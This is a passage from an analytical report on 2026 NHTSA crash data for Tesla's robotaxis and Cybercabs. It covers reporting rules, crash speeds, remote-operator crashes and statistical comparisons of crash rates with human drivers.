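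The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, encountered these limits when it used the data to compare Level 4 cars with human drivers. IIHS (2026) discarded 25% of the unique records it examined because the event was not on a public road, a human was driving, or there had been no crash. It judged 78% of the remaining crashes less severe than those that people typically report to the police. The current version's damage threshold may have removed some of these, but the pothole and curb crashes show that the data still include very minor events.

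### The 2026 renewal

NHTSA needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget to collect information from companies in this way. Its previous three-year approval was from March 2023. In March 2026, NHTSA proposed renewing the approval for another three years and received fourteen comments, most of which were supportive but asked for changes.

Consumer Reports (2026) wanted fewer redactions, arguing that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely if ever be confidential. It also objected to the "notice" rule, which lets a manufacturer avoid reporting by not collecting the relevant data. It cited Ford, which had been monitoring its driver assistance system for internal purposes but only learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post, two weeks after it happened. Consumer Reports wanted manufacturers to be required to identify and report crashes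 wherever they have the technical means to monitor their cars.

IIHS asked NHTSA to ban redacting entire narratives and to keep a single up-to-date record for each crash. It also wanted companies to report their monthly mileage by location, the level of automation in use just before impact, and whether a remote worker was driving or only advising. The last two details would fix the weaknesses in the engagement and operator fields that make some Tesla crashes hard to interpret.

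NHTSA turned down nearly all of this. In its notice of 26 May 2026, it said that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, although it would keep reviewing what companies designate as confidential. It described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to score companies against each other. It also said that it could ask for mileage when it investigates, and that independent verification would delay the reports. These points are fair as far as defect investigators are concerned, since NHTSA can read the unredacted narratives and demand more, but they don't help a passenger in Austin who wants to know how the Philadelphia crash happened.

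NHTSA kept the order "in its current form", and coverage of the November release gives no sign of a later amendment. The third amendment runs for three years from 24 April 2025. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to comment on what companies must report.

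## Do the low speeds of the driverless crashes show a limit of the system?

Electrek concluded from the eight crashes that speed is the biggest limitation of Tesla's self-driving program. The opening of its article, which AutoSpies reproduces, contrasts the four driverless crashes, none above 5 mph, with the supervised crash at 53 mph in Philadelphia. AutoPro goes further, writing that driverless Cybercabs operate only at very low speeds and that the Philadelphia crash shows that high-speed driving is the program's biggest technical barrier.

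There is good evidence from sources other than the crashes that Tesla keeps its driverless cars off fast roads. But the eight crashes barely help to show whether the software drives badly at high speed. They would help only if the recorded speeds reflected how well the cars were driving, the driverless cars and the test cars were comparable, and there were enough fast crashes to form a pattern.

### What a crash speed of 5 mph means

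The speed in a crash report is the Cybercab's own speed shortly before the crash. If a truck doing 40 mph runs into a Cybercab waiting at a red light, the reported speed is 0 mph. Another vehicle hit the Cybercab in two of the driverless crashes, so its low speed in those two is not evidence of how well it drives at higher speeds.

In the other two, the Cybercab drove into a pothole at 5 mph and off a curb at 3 mph. These speeds are more informative, but if anything they count against Electrek's conclusion. If speed were the system's main weakness, it should do well at such low speeds, when it has the most time to work out where it is going. The software may not have been driving, because Tesla has told lawmakers that its remote operators can control cars traveling below 10 mph, according to Samaa TV's *Tesla robotaxis involved in two remotely operated crashes in Texas*. All four driverless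 crashes happened below that speed.

A low crash speed can also be a sign of good driving, because the car may have braked hard before the impact. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said that the car had braked from roughly 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and NHTSA said that the child had minor injuries, according to CBS News. The braking removed at least 87% of the car's energy of motion. Waymo also claims, based on its own modeling, that a human driver would probably have reacted more slowly and hit the child at twice the speed, as Electrek noted.

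AutoPro confuses the speed at which cars crash with the speed at which they drive when it claims that driverless Cybercabs only operate at very low speeds. Tesla's robotaxis have had faster crashes on city streets. Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* lists one at 18 mph in October 2025 and one in September 2025 in which a car hit an animal at 27 mph. Autoblog's *Tesla Robotaxi Faces Fresh Safety Concerns After 5 New Crashes* adds a collision with a fixed object at 17 mph. Those cars were Model Ys with safety monitors aboard, but AutoPro gives no evidence that Tesla makes the Cybercab drive more slowly.

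### Slow crashes are normal for automated cars

NHTSA staff analyzed 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated driving system was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Wiacek (2026) presented the results in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* at an engineering meeting in January 2026. All but 56 of the crashes involved light vehicles, and the rest involved heavy vehicles, shuttles and a few Level 3 prototypes. The period ends just before Tesla's first reported robotaxi crashes in July 2025, so the analysis shows what was normal at other companies.

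The automated car was stationary in about 60% of the crashes that happened with the system engaged. Wiacek also compared the cars' speeds with the speed limit, which averaged 30 mph:

| Car's speed | No safety driver | Safety driver, system engaged | Safety driver had switched the system off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 63% | 58% | 23% |
| More than 20 mph below the limit | 15% | 21% | 32% |
| 10 to 20 mph below | 14% | 9% | 30% |
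| 5 to 10 mph below | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Within 5 mph of the limit | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| 5 to 10 mph above | 0% | 0% | 1% |

In 78% of the crashes without a safety driver, the car was stopped or traveling more than 20 mph below the limit. A Cybercab doing 5 mph on a 30 mph street would count. If each driverless crash has a 78% chance of being that slow, all four out of four will be about 37% of the time, so any other robotaxi company could easily have had the same run of slow crashes.

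That calculation slightly favors the Cybercab. Most of the 1,493 crashes date from before the June 2025 rule change, which excluded many minor scrapes caused by other drivers, so crashes involving stationary cars should now make up a smaller share of the data. Even so, four slow crashes would not be surprising.

The crash types help to explain the low speeds. Of the crashes involving light vehicles, 31% were rear-end crashes, 21% were sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, and 20% fell into a mixed category consisting mostly of backing crashes. The automated car was the one hit in 97% of the rear-end crashes, 94% of the same-direction sideswipes and 95% of the backing crashes. Altogether, another vehicle hit an automated car in one of these three ways in about 63% of the light-vehicle crashes.

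*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) quotes some of the narratives behind the same figures. In one, a robotaxi had stopped in a parking lot with its hazard lights on to pick up a rider when a car in a nearby space reversed into its side. In others, riders opened a door into the path of a passing vehicle. Robotaxis spend a lot of time stopped in awkward places to pick people up. The Cybercab's parking-lot and rear-end crashes are typical of this record.

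Its other two driverless crashes, hitting a pothole and dropping off a curb, are less typical. Both are single-vehicle crashes, which make up at most about 12% of the total in Wiacek's figures, counting cars that drove forward into something and cars that left the road. At that rate, two or more of four crashes would be single-vehicle only about 7% of the time. The closest category in Espeland's breakdown, "speed bump/other undercarriage impact", covers about 14 of the 1,033 crashes that happened with the system engaged and no safety driver.

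This is only a hint, because it rests on two events picked out after the fact, and the newer rules exclude low-cost scrapes caused by other drivers, which raises the share of single-vehicle crashes. But if later releases include more crashes involving potholes and curbs, the more likely weakness would be in recognizing the surface and edges of the road, which is a different problem from speed.

### The test cars are not a fair comparison

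Unlike the test cars, the driverless Cybercabs drove only on city streets, so their lack of highway crashes doesn't show how safely they would drive on highways.

The stricter reporting rules for driverless cars widen the gap, and could produce Electrek's pattern by themselves. Suppose two fleets ran identical software on identical roads, and each had 18 minor crashes below 10 mph and two crashes above 40 mph that set off air bags. Nearly all 20 could appear in the data under the driverless rules, but only the two fast ones would appear under the Level 2 rules. A reader comparing the two lists would conclude that one fleet had trouble with speed, although both drove equally well.

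The reporting rules for driverless cars cover some very gentle contacts. Loynds mentions a Tesla robotaxi collision with an SUV at 0.40 mph, a small fraction of walking pace.

Another reason for caution is that test and driverless Cybercabs would have different mixes of crash speeds even with the same software, because a human can intervene only in the test cars. In Wiacek's table, the car was stationary in only 23% of crashes when a safety driver had deliberately switched the system off, compared with 58% when a safety driver was aboard and the system was still engaged. A likely explanation is that people take over when a moving car is heading for trouble, but rarely do so at a red light.

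### How much does the 53 mph crash add?

The test cars' record also includes too few high-speed crashes to support the argument. Of the three test-driver crashes with known speeds, only the one in Philadelphia happened at high speed.

A single crash can still reveal a serious weakness if we know how it happened. Electrek would have a strong case if the Cybercab had approached stopped traffic at 53 mph in clear weather and failed to brake, but almost no case if another driver had swerved into the Cybercab's lane just before impact. We could normally tell such cases apart by reading the crash narrative, but Tesla withheld it.

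Speed does matter a great deal for how bad a crash can be. A car's energy of motion, or kinetic energy, is half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

A car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so a Cybercab at 53 mph has (53 ÷ 5)², or about 112, times as much kinetic energy as one at 5 mph. At 11 mph, it has about five times as much as at 5 mph.

That is the energy the car brings to the crash, and the crash may release only a small part of it. When two cars of equal mass collide and move off together, the energy that goes into bending metal is ¼m times the square of the *difference* in their speeds. The Philadelphia crash could therefore have been very severe or quite mild:

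- If the other car had stopped, each car's speed changed by about 26 mph.
- If the other car was moving in the same direction at 45 mph, each car's speed changed by only about 4 mph. The crash would have released about one forty-fourth as much energy, only slightly more than a Cybercab hitting a wall at 5 mph.

Injury researchers usually relate the risk of injury to this change in speed, known as delta-v, because it determines how violently the crash throws people around inside the car. The risk is low at a few miles per hour and rises steeply above that. Estimating the risk in the Philadelphia crash would require knowing what the other car was doing and whether the Cybercab braked.

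The same reasoning may explain why a test-driver crash at 5 mph in Austin led to hospital treatment while the 11 mph crash in Lehi did not. If a faster vehicle hit the Cybercab in Austin, the people in both vehicles could have felt a much harder jolt than one would expect at 5 mph.

### Tesla's driverless cars avoid highways

The best evidence for a speed limitation is that Tesla's robotaxis still did not use highways such as MoPac and US-183 in mid-September 2026. Lambert calls this a limitation that Tesla "still hasn't solved". By June, Tesla was already offering rides without a monitor in "the entire Austin Metro area", according to a company post quoted in Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026), so the restriction evidently concerned the type of road and not the part of town.

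In August, Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Freeway Access May Be Coming to Texas Cities* (2026) reported claims by a Tesla sales representative and another employee that freeway access was coming soon or that the service areas would grow. Tesla had announced neither change, and a month later the Cybercab with the 70-minute detour was still taking surface streets.

Tesla may have imposed the restriction out of caution about speed, but there are other plausible reasons. A robotaxi that gets confused on a side street can stop, and a remote operator can drive it out of the way at under 10 mph. That would be dangerous in the middle of a highway, where the car would first have to reach a shoulder or an exit by itself. Tesla may therefore trust the software to drive at 65 mph but not yet to get the car to safety when something goes wrong at that speed. Either way, Tesla has not shown the public that its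 cars can handle highways with nobody at the wheel.

More miles on city streets won't settle whether the low crash speeds show a limit of the system. Tesla reported 438,000 miles without a monitor in Austin in the week ending 18 October, 30% more than the week before (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). If the highway restriction still applied then, all those miles were on slower roads.

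Physics also gives a reason to expect trouble at higher speeds, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With fairly gentle braking of 3 meters per second squared, and not counting reaction time, a car needs less than 3 feet (0.8 m) to stop from 5 mph, about 92 feet (28 m) from 29 mph and about 307 feet (94 m) from 53 mph. To stop comfortably, software that relies on cameras must recognize a hazard from at least that far away, and a distant object fills less of the picture. Electrek's argument therefore has a plausible physical basis, but the same physics applies to every camera-based system and doesn't show whether Tesla's falls short.

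### The pothole in Dallas

A Tesla Model Y's pothole crash in Dallas in September is better evidence about speed than any of the four driverless Cybercab crashes. According to the filing reproduced by The Machine Record, the car was going about 29 mph near a work zone, and one rider later alleged that they had sought medical care.

The Austin Cybercab hit a pothole at 5 mph in the same month, and nobody was reported hurt. The two cases can be roughly compared because they involved the same kind of hazard and related software, but the Dallas car had about 34 times as much kinetic energy for its weight. Most of that energy stayed in the car's forward motion, since a pothole doesn't stop a car. However, a faster car hits the far edge of the hole harder, which gives the riders a sharper jolt. The depth of each pothole also matters, and neither is known.

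We can't tell whether 29 mph was too fast. A driver could reasonably be expected to slow down near a work zone, where the road surface is often poor, but the account doesn't include the speed limit or how visible the hole was. The crash does show that a software error, if this was one, can have consequences for riders at ordinary city speeds, not just on highways.

Tesla's own tally of injuries may leave this case out. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an AI-generated Chinese news item, Tesla's first robotaxi safety report counted no injuries up to 18 October. If that summary is right, Tesla presumably did not count an injury that a customer alleged but nobody confirmed, whereas on NHTSA's form companies are asked to report the worst injury alleged.

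### Ordinary Teslas on highways

Far more evidence about Tesla's software at speed comes from customers' cars, where a human supervises it. Motorhead counted 536 highway crashes with air bag deployments from January to September 2026 among Teslas using driver assistance, up 160% from the year before. Such crashes on other roads rose 186%, to 414. Motorhead concludes that the growing share of city driving is increasing crashes because cities are more complex than highways. Electrek draws nearly the opposite conclusion.

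In Tesla's safety reports, non-highway driving made up 36% of miles in November 2025 and 42% in October 2026. Based on those shares, air bag crashes were roughly 7% to 37% more frequent per mile off the highway than on it, so speed does not stand out as the main problem here.

These numbers are imperfect because the crash count covers Tesla's driver assistance in general, while the mileage shares come from its reports on Full Self-Driving, and supervising drivers prevent an unknown number of crashes on both kinds of road. The numbers could also support Electrek's idea. Highways have no pedestrians, traffic lights or oncoming cars in the next lane, so human drivers usually crash less per mile there than in town. If Tesla's supervised cars crash only slightly less per mile on highways, the software may be relatively weak at speed. Comparing these numbers with human drivers' air bag crashes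 on the same two kinds of road would test Electrek's idea much better than the Cybercab's eight crashes do.

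## What part do remote human drivers play in Tesla's robotaxi crashes?

Tesla employees driving robotaxis remotely caused five of the 43 robotaxi crashes the company reported from July 2025 to September 2026, according to Motorhead. Public accounts don't show whether a remote operator was driving in any of the four driverless Cybercab crashes, though two of them could fit the pattern of the five known cases.

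### Advising a car and driving it

J3016, the SAE standard that defines the automation levels, distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises the automated system, for example by confirming that it can go around a parked truck, and the system keeps driving. In remote driving, a person elsewhere, called a remote operator or teleoperator, steers, brakes and accelerates.

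Remote assistance is compatible with a claim of Level 4 because the system still does all the driving. Remote driving is harder to reconcile with that claim because a person is steering the car. However, a Level 4 system that can't continue only has to stop safely by itself, and doesn't have to resume driving on its own. A robotaxi can therefore still be Level 4 if it stops safely on a quiet street and waits for a remote operator, but not if it needs the operator to prevent a crash by taking control while it is moving.

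Brad Munchen, the Tesla critic who writes Motorhead, argues that the five crashes cast doubt on Tesla's self-declared Level 4 status but accepts that they don't rule it out. In four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took control, which is consistent with Level 4 if the car had stopped somewhere safe. The narrative of the fifth crash gives no reason for the takeover.

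Tesla's software has at least attempted the kind of safe stop that Level 4 requires. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces a January 2026 narrative in which uneven pavement punctured a tire. The car slowed and began to pull over by itself, but hit the corner of a curb on the way.

### From a stuck car to a collision

The narratives describe a takeover in roughly three steps: the car stops or can't proceed, someone asks for help, and a remote operator drives it. In the two earliest cases, the safety monitor in the car made the request. It is less clear how a request starts when nobody is aboard.

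The first known crash of this kind happened in Austin in July 2025, within weeks of the service's launch. A Model Y had stopped on the right side of a street and was not moving forward, so the safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator "took over vehicle control and gradually increased vehicle speed", according to the narrative quoted in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*. The operator then turned left across the street, drove up the curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.

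*Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* reports that no passengers were aboard, but the safety monitor had minor injuries that did not require hospitalization. Motorhead counts only two injury crashes among the 19 that Tesla reported with safety monitors aboard, so a remote human driver caused one of the two. In the other, an SUV rear-ended the robotaxi.

The second crash happened in Austin in January 2026, according to the filing reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). A Model Y was driving along a street when the safety monitor asked for help with navigation. Once the car had stopped, a remote operator took control, continued straight and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. The crash scraped the front-left fender and tire. The monitor was the only person aboard, and Tesla reported no injuries.

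Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) treats this as another case of the software getting stuck. That may be right, but the narrative doesn't explain why the monitor wanted help or why the car stopped. The monitor may have seen the construction site ahead and asked for help before the software had failed.

In May 2026, a Model Y with no passengers stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston. While getting remote help, it went onto a grassy slope, then hit what Tesla called a "hidden tree stump" at 2 mph, causing minor damage. Electrek notes that Tesla had only three active robotaxis in Houston, about a month after starting service there, and takes the crash as a sign of how often the cars need rescuing. One rescue isn't enough to establish how often they happen, but it would be a surprising coincidence if the only rescue in Houston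 had also ended in a crash.

Less is known about the fourth and fifth remotely driven crashes, but they probably happened between July and September, a period that includes the Cybercab's first four weeks of service. Electrek's article of 20 July counted only three remotely driven crashes. Another vehicle caused both of the June crashes that Alvarez listed in August. The third June crash, missing from that list, is probably one that Electrek describes, in which an SUV reversed into a robotaxi in an Austin parking lot and Tesla filed a five-day report.

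### Do the filings support the count of five?

The filings from January and May 2026 both list the automated driving system as "verified engaged", and Munchen writes that all five filings do. Even with the 30-second window, that entry may be wrong for the Houston car, because the operator could have been maneuvering it for more than 30 seconds before the crash. The filing gives no times for the handover.

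The evidence also supports Munchen's finding that Tesla left the remote operator unmarked in two reports. The January filing lists the driver or operator type as "None", although its narrative describes a teleoperator taking control. Electrek reports that the Houston filing was the first of Tesla's 22 to list a remote operator in that field, so the July 2025 report must have lacked the label too. These are evidently Munchen's two unmarked cases, which would mean that Tesla has labeled all three remotely driven crashes since then. That suggests its reporting has improved.

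The older entries remain misleading for anyone who searches the data without reading the narratives. Platform Aeronaut also reproduces a filing about a collision between an SUV and a robotaxi that was stopped at an intersection. The operator type in that filing is "None", as in the barricade crash.

The claim that a person was driving is clear for the July 2025 and January 2026 crashes, in which the operator "took over vehicle control". The wording for the Houston crash is vaguer. In the filing reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, the system was "being supported remotely" and a "remote assistance operator" was recovering the vehicle when "they made contact" with the stump. Under J3016, remote assistance would mean that the software was still driving. The operator type, "Remote (Commercial / Test)", doesn't settle the question because it covers both remote driving and remote assistance.

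Munchen and Electrek are probably right that the operator was driving. The narrative describes the operator as recovering the car, and someone only giving advice would not normally "make contact" with anything. But Tesla's wording makes remote driving sound like remote assistance, and the report would be clearer if it stated who was steering.

Munchen also found that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 involved a remote operator driving. Remote operators were driving in five of Tesla's 43 crashes, or about 12%. At that rate, Waymo and Zoox would have had more than 300 such crashes. The gap is too large to be chance, but a difference in practice can explain it, because a company that doesn't drive its cars remotely can't have this kind of crash. The comparison shows that Tesla works differently, but doesn't show that its remote operators drive worse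 than anyone else's. It would also miss any crash in which the software followed bad advice from a Waymo or Zoox worker.

### Was anyone driving the Cybercabs remotely?

Loynds doesn't connect a remote operator to any of the four driverless Cybercab crashes, so a remote operator could have been driving in none, one or two of them.

In two of the four crashes, the parking-lot and rear-end ones, another vehicle ran into the Cybercab. A remote operator could have been driving in either, but probably didn't cause the crash. By contrast, Munchen considers Tesla at fault in all five remotely driven crashes.

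Remote driving is a more plausible explanation for the pothole and curb crashes. When a car crosses a sidewalk and drops off a curb at 3 mph, an operator could well have been trying to get it out of an awkward spot, much like the car on the grassy slope in Houston. The software could equally have misread the edge of the road.

The crash counts also don't help much in telling whether the missing remotely driven crashes involved a Cybercab. Tesla reported 18 driverless crashes from July to September. Four involved Cybercabs, and two were probably the missing crashes. If those two were picked at random from the 18, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one involved a Cybercab.

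Loynds gives weak evidence in the other direction. Right after mentioning takeovers, he refers to small collisions with poles and dumpsters, and to one with an SUV at 0.40 mph. If he means collisions during takeovers, the ones with a dumpster and an SUV could be the fourth and fifth cases, and neither matches the pothole or curb crash. But he may be describing Tesla's robotaxi crashes in general, which include one in January 2026 when the software reversed into a wooden pole by itself.

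Cybercabs have remote staff. Motorhead includes a video that it describes as an Austin police officer talking to a Cybercab teleoperator, but the conversation isn't evidence of remote driving, and the video doesn't connect anyone to the four crashes. The narratives and operator entries in the four Cybercab filings may show whether a remote operator was driving. Until someone reports what they contain, it would be wrong to blame either the software or a remote operator for the curb crash.

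### Did every takeover end in a collision?

Loynds writes, correctly, that every takeover in the crash reports resulted in a collision. But readers can infer almost nothing from this about how risky takeovers are, because companies file these reports only when there has been a crash. If an operator gets a robotaxi out of a dead-end street without hitting anything, Tesla has nothing to report.

Loynds is repeating a point from Electrek, whose July article was more careful. It explained that Tesla doesn't disclose how often operators intervene, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate. But it added that every intervention in a crash report had ended in a collision, as though this were a separate finding. Motorhead's subtitle makes a related mistake by referring to teleoperators "intervening 5 times". Five is the number of known crashes, and the number of interventions could be much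 higher.

The missing figure is the total number of takeovers. Motorhead puts the driverless fleet's mileage at nearly 2 million through September 2026, with three remotely driven crashes since rides without monitors began in January. Two invented examples show how much depends on the total:

- If the cars needed a remote driver once every 1,000 miles, there were about 2,000 takeovers, and roughly 1 in 670 ended in a reported crash.
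- If they needed one every 20,000 miles, there were about 100 takeovers, and 3 in 100 ended in a reported crash.

The first would suggest that operators are competent but the software often gets stuck, so the remedy would be better software. The second would suggest that the software rarely gets stuck but operators are less competent, in which case they would need better equipment or training.

A useful disclosure would give the number of takeovers, the distance that remote operators drove and the number of collisions, including those too minor to report. It would also compare these operators with another group, ideally employees who recover stuck cars in person. Comparing them with ordinary drivers would be unfair, since remote operators take over mostly in places the software could not handle.

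Three of the 24 driverless crashes, or one in eight, apparently involved remote driving, which must make up far less than an eighth of the miles driven. If operators had moved a car 200 feet in each of 2,000 takeovers, they would have driven only about 76 miles. Remote driving therefore almost certainly leads to more reported crashes per mile than the software does. Some of that is because operators take over in harder situations, and the three crashes may all have been trivial, but using remote drivers as a backup clearly carries some risk.

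### How Tesla and Waymo recover a stuck car

Tesla lets its remote operators drive at less than 10 mph to reposition or recover a vehicle, according to the news site SelfDrivingCars360. Tesla says it allows this so that an operator can move a car without waiting for emergency responders or Tesla's field staff, Samaa TV reports.

This is a reasonable argument. A stranded robotaxi can block traffic or an ambulance, and the longer it sits there, the more likely someone is to run into it. The crash reports record the fences and tree stumps that operators hit, but not any collisions they prevented by moving a car out of the road. The argument is stronger for the Cybercab than for the Model Y, because the Cybercab has no steering wheel, so a police officer or field worker can't get in and drive it away.

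It is uncertain when Tesla first disclosed the practice. Engadget writes that Tesla told lawmakers about it in March 2025, three months before the robotaxi service opened. March 2026 seems more likely, since Waymo described its own remote operations to a senator in February 2026. Without a firm date, it is unclear whether the speed limit already applied when the Austin car hit the fence in July 2025. The three crashes with known speeds happened at 8, 9 and 2 mph, all within the limit.

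Waymo, by contrast, wrote in a letter to Senator Ed Markey, quoted by Electrek, that it "has not used remote driving". Its remote staff give guidance, which the automated system can accept or reject. Engadget reports that remote workers at other self-driving services also typically advise the software and don't drive the cars.

Waymo's one exception allows a specially trained employee to prompt a stuck car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, to get it out of a traffic lane. Waymo said it had never used this function outside training, but it was presumably prepared to do so if necessary. The two companies therefore disagree more about how much freedom to give the person moving the car remotely than about whether remote movement is ever acceptable.

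The speed limits considerably affect how hard a car can hit something. A car at 10 mph has 25 times the kinetic energy of one at 2 mph. The fence crash, at 8 mph, was fast enough to injure someone, while the Houston operator's crash, at 2 mph, only damaged the car.

Waymo's method has drawbacks that don't appear in its crash reports. If its staff can't get a stuck car moving by giving it guidance, the car may have to wait for someone to collect it. A fair comparison of the two policies would require data on how long each company's cars stay stuck and what happens around them in the meantime. The description of Waymo's practice also comes from the company itself, although the absence of remotely driven crashes in its reports is consistent with it.

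### Do delay and a limited view explain the crashes?

Electrek says remote driving is difficult because the cellular connection adds delay and the driver has limited awareness of what is around the car and no physical feel for it. All three reasons are plausible, but the article gives no measurements, and the narratives of the three crashes with known details don't mention a slow connection or a poor picture.

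Delay matters because the operator sees the road slightly late and the car then receives the operator's commands slightly late. The distance a car covers in the meantime is its speed multiplied by the total delay:

d = vt

With a total delay of a quarter of a second, a car at 9 mph travels about 3.3 feet (1 m) before it can respond, on top of the distance it covers while the operator reacts. At 2 mph it travels about 9 inches (22 cm). A few feet could easily determine whether the car passes a barricade or scrapes it.

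A short delay is less likely to explain the fence crash. The car started from a standstill, crossed to the other side of the street and climbed a curb. If it travelled 30 feet, it would have needed more than two and a half seconds even at a constant 8 mph, and longer because it had to accelerate. An operator with a quarter-second delay should have had time to brake. A frozen picture, a confusing camera view or a mistake with the controls would explain it better, but there is no evidence for any of these in particular.

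The other two crashes are somewhat more consistent with the remote operator having a limited view. The January car scraped its front-left corner, which suggests that the operator misjudged the gap. The filing gives the time as 03:44, so it would have been dark in Austin whether that was local time or Coordinated Universal Time. The Houston crash happened during the day, but Tesla described the stump as "hidden". A driver in the car might have missed it too, though they could have gotten out to look before driving across the grass.

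In each of the first two crashes, an employee in the car did not prevent the remote operator's mistake. Engadget reports that the safety monitor was behind the wheel both times, but that would not explain why Tesla needed a remote driver. It would make more sense if the monitor was in the passenger seat, where correcting the steering would have been harder.

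## How does the crash rate compare with human drivers and other robotaxis?

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate the Cybercab's crash rate, which is usually measured per mile driven, because Tesla has not published the car's mileage. On 2 December 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. But according to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, that total combines the Model Y and the Cybercab, and it is unclear whether it includes supervised driving.

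Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 1 million miles without a monitor when the Cybercab launched on 3 September, according to Electrek. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's quarterly results, puts the total at nearly 3.2 million km, or about 2 million miles, by the end of the month. The whole driverless fleet therefore drove about 1 million miles during the four weeks in which the four driverless Cybercab crashes probably happened, and Cybercabs can't have driven more than that. They crashed once every 25,000 miles if they drove 10% of the fleet's miles, or once every 100,000 if they drove 40%.

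Comparing the Cybercab's crash rate with the Model Y's also requires the Cybercab's missing share of the miles. Cybercabs had four of September's six driverless crashes. At launch, they made up 14% of the Tesla robotaxis on the Texas register. If they also drove 14% of the miles, and both models were equally likely to crash per mile, Cybercabs would have four or more of six crashes only about 0.5% of the time. The result would then be a warning about the new car or the places where Tesla uses it. If they drove 40% of the miles, the chance would be about 18%, and the result would mean little. Tesla was adding Cybercabs quickly that autumn, so their share probably rose during the month, but nobody has published by how much.

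### How much chance can hide in a small count

Even with the mileage, four crashes would give only a rough rate. Statisticians usually model counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If the expected number of crashes is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k is:

P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) ÷ k!

The expected number of crashes is the average we would see if the same cars drove the same miles many times. The actual count in any month varies around that average by chance.

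Four observed crashes are consistent with an expected number from 1.1 to 10.2, the exact 95% range. If the true average were 1.1, there would be a 2.5% chance of four or more crashes, and if it were 10.2, there would be a 2.5% chance of four or fewer. The top of the range is more than nine times the bottom, so the same four crashes could come from a car with a good safety record in an unlucky month or a much less safe car in a lucky one.

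For all eight Cybercab crashes, the range is 3.5 to 15.8. It is proportionally narrower but less useful, because it combines crashes of driverless cars and supervised test cars, which are reported under different rules. The ranges account only for chance, not for late reports or crashes that Tesla didn't have to report.

### The record of the whole driverless fleet

A crash rate can be calculated for Tesla's robotaxis as a group. Motorhead counted 43 crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a safety monitor aboard and 24 without. The 24 without a monitor have all happened since May 2026. Over nearly 2 million miles, those 24 come to one reported crash per 83,000 miles, with a 95% range of about 56,000 to 130,000.

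Both halves of that calculation agree with other figures. Electrek had counted 22 Tesla robotaxi reports by 20 July, which matches the 19 crashes with monitors plus the three driverless ones from May. The mileage comes from Tesla, and its published totals are at least consistent with one another:

| Date (2026) | Driverless miles so far | Average growth per week since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
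| Late July | 380,000 | |
| 3 September | 1 million | 17% |
| 30 September | about 2 million | 20% |
| 18 October | 3.1 million | 19% |

Tesla's mileage grew so similarly before and after the launch that ordinary expansion can explain how it reached 1 million miles. It is also possible that Tesla added Cybercab test miles to the total, as a reader commenting on Electrek's article suspected.

Tesla's driverless cars seem to have become safer, although Motorhead says in its headline that Tesla's robotaxis have become less safe and in its subtitle that crashes rose faster than miles. Reported crashes tripled from six in the second quarter to 18 in the third, while 苏 reports that driverless mileage grew eightfold. The improvement came in September. Until then the fleet had 18 crashes in about 1 million miles, or one per 56,000. In September it had six in roughly the same distance, or one per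 165,000. If the risk per mile had stayed constant, a split this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time.

If late reports add three more crashes for September, the probability would rise to about 12%, and chance would again be a reasonable explanation.

### Do Tesla's robotaxis crash four to eight times as often as people?

The best-known comparison with human drivers dates from February 2026, when Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 and got one crash per 57,000 miles. Tesla's safety report gave one minor collision per 229,000 miles for the average driver, and a figure attributed to NHTSA was one crash per 500,000 miles. At those rates, human drivers would have about 3.5 or 1.6 crashes over 800,000 miles, so Tesla's crash rate appeared to be four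 times the human rate by the first benchmark and more than eight times by the second.

Chance doesn't explain the gap, because even the low end of the 95% range for 14 crashes (about 7.7 to 23.5) is more than twice what either benchmark predicts. But the crash count and the benchmarks measure different things.

Tesla's 14 crashes included very light contacts. Among the five newest, Gioino lists two in which a robotaxi backed into an object, one at 1 mph and the other at 2 mph. The human figure of one crash per 500,000 miles covers only crashes that the police recorded, as EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) acknowledges, and a person who touched a pole at walking pace would rarely call the police. According to Waymo, NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. If 60% are missing,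 one recorded crash per 500,000 miles means one actual crash per 200,000. EVXL also uses the 200,000-mile figure and concludes that Tesla's cars crashed about 3.5 times as often as human drivers.

Even after that correction, the comparison has another mismatch. The 500,000-mile figure is close to the national rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles given in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). That rate counts a collision between two cars as one crash, even though it involves two drivers. A robotaxi company reports each time one of its own cars is involved. If every crash involved two cars, one crash per 500,000 miles would mean the average car was in a crash every 250,000 miles.

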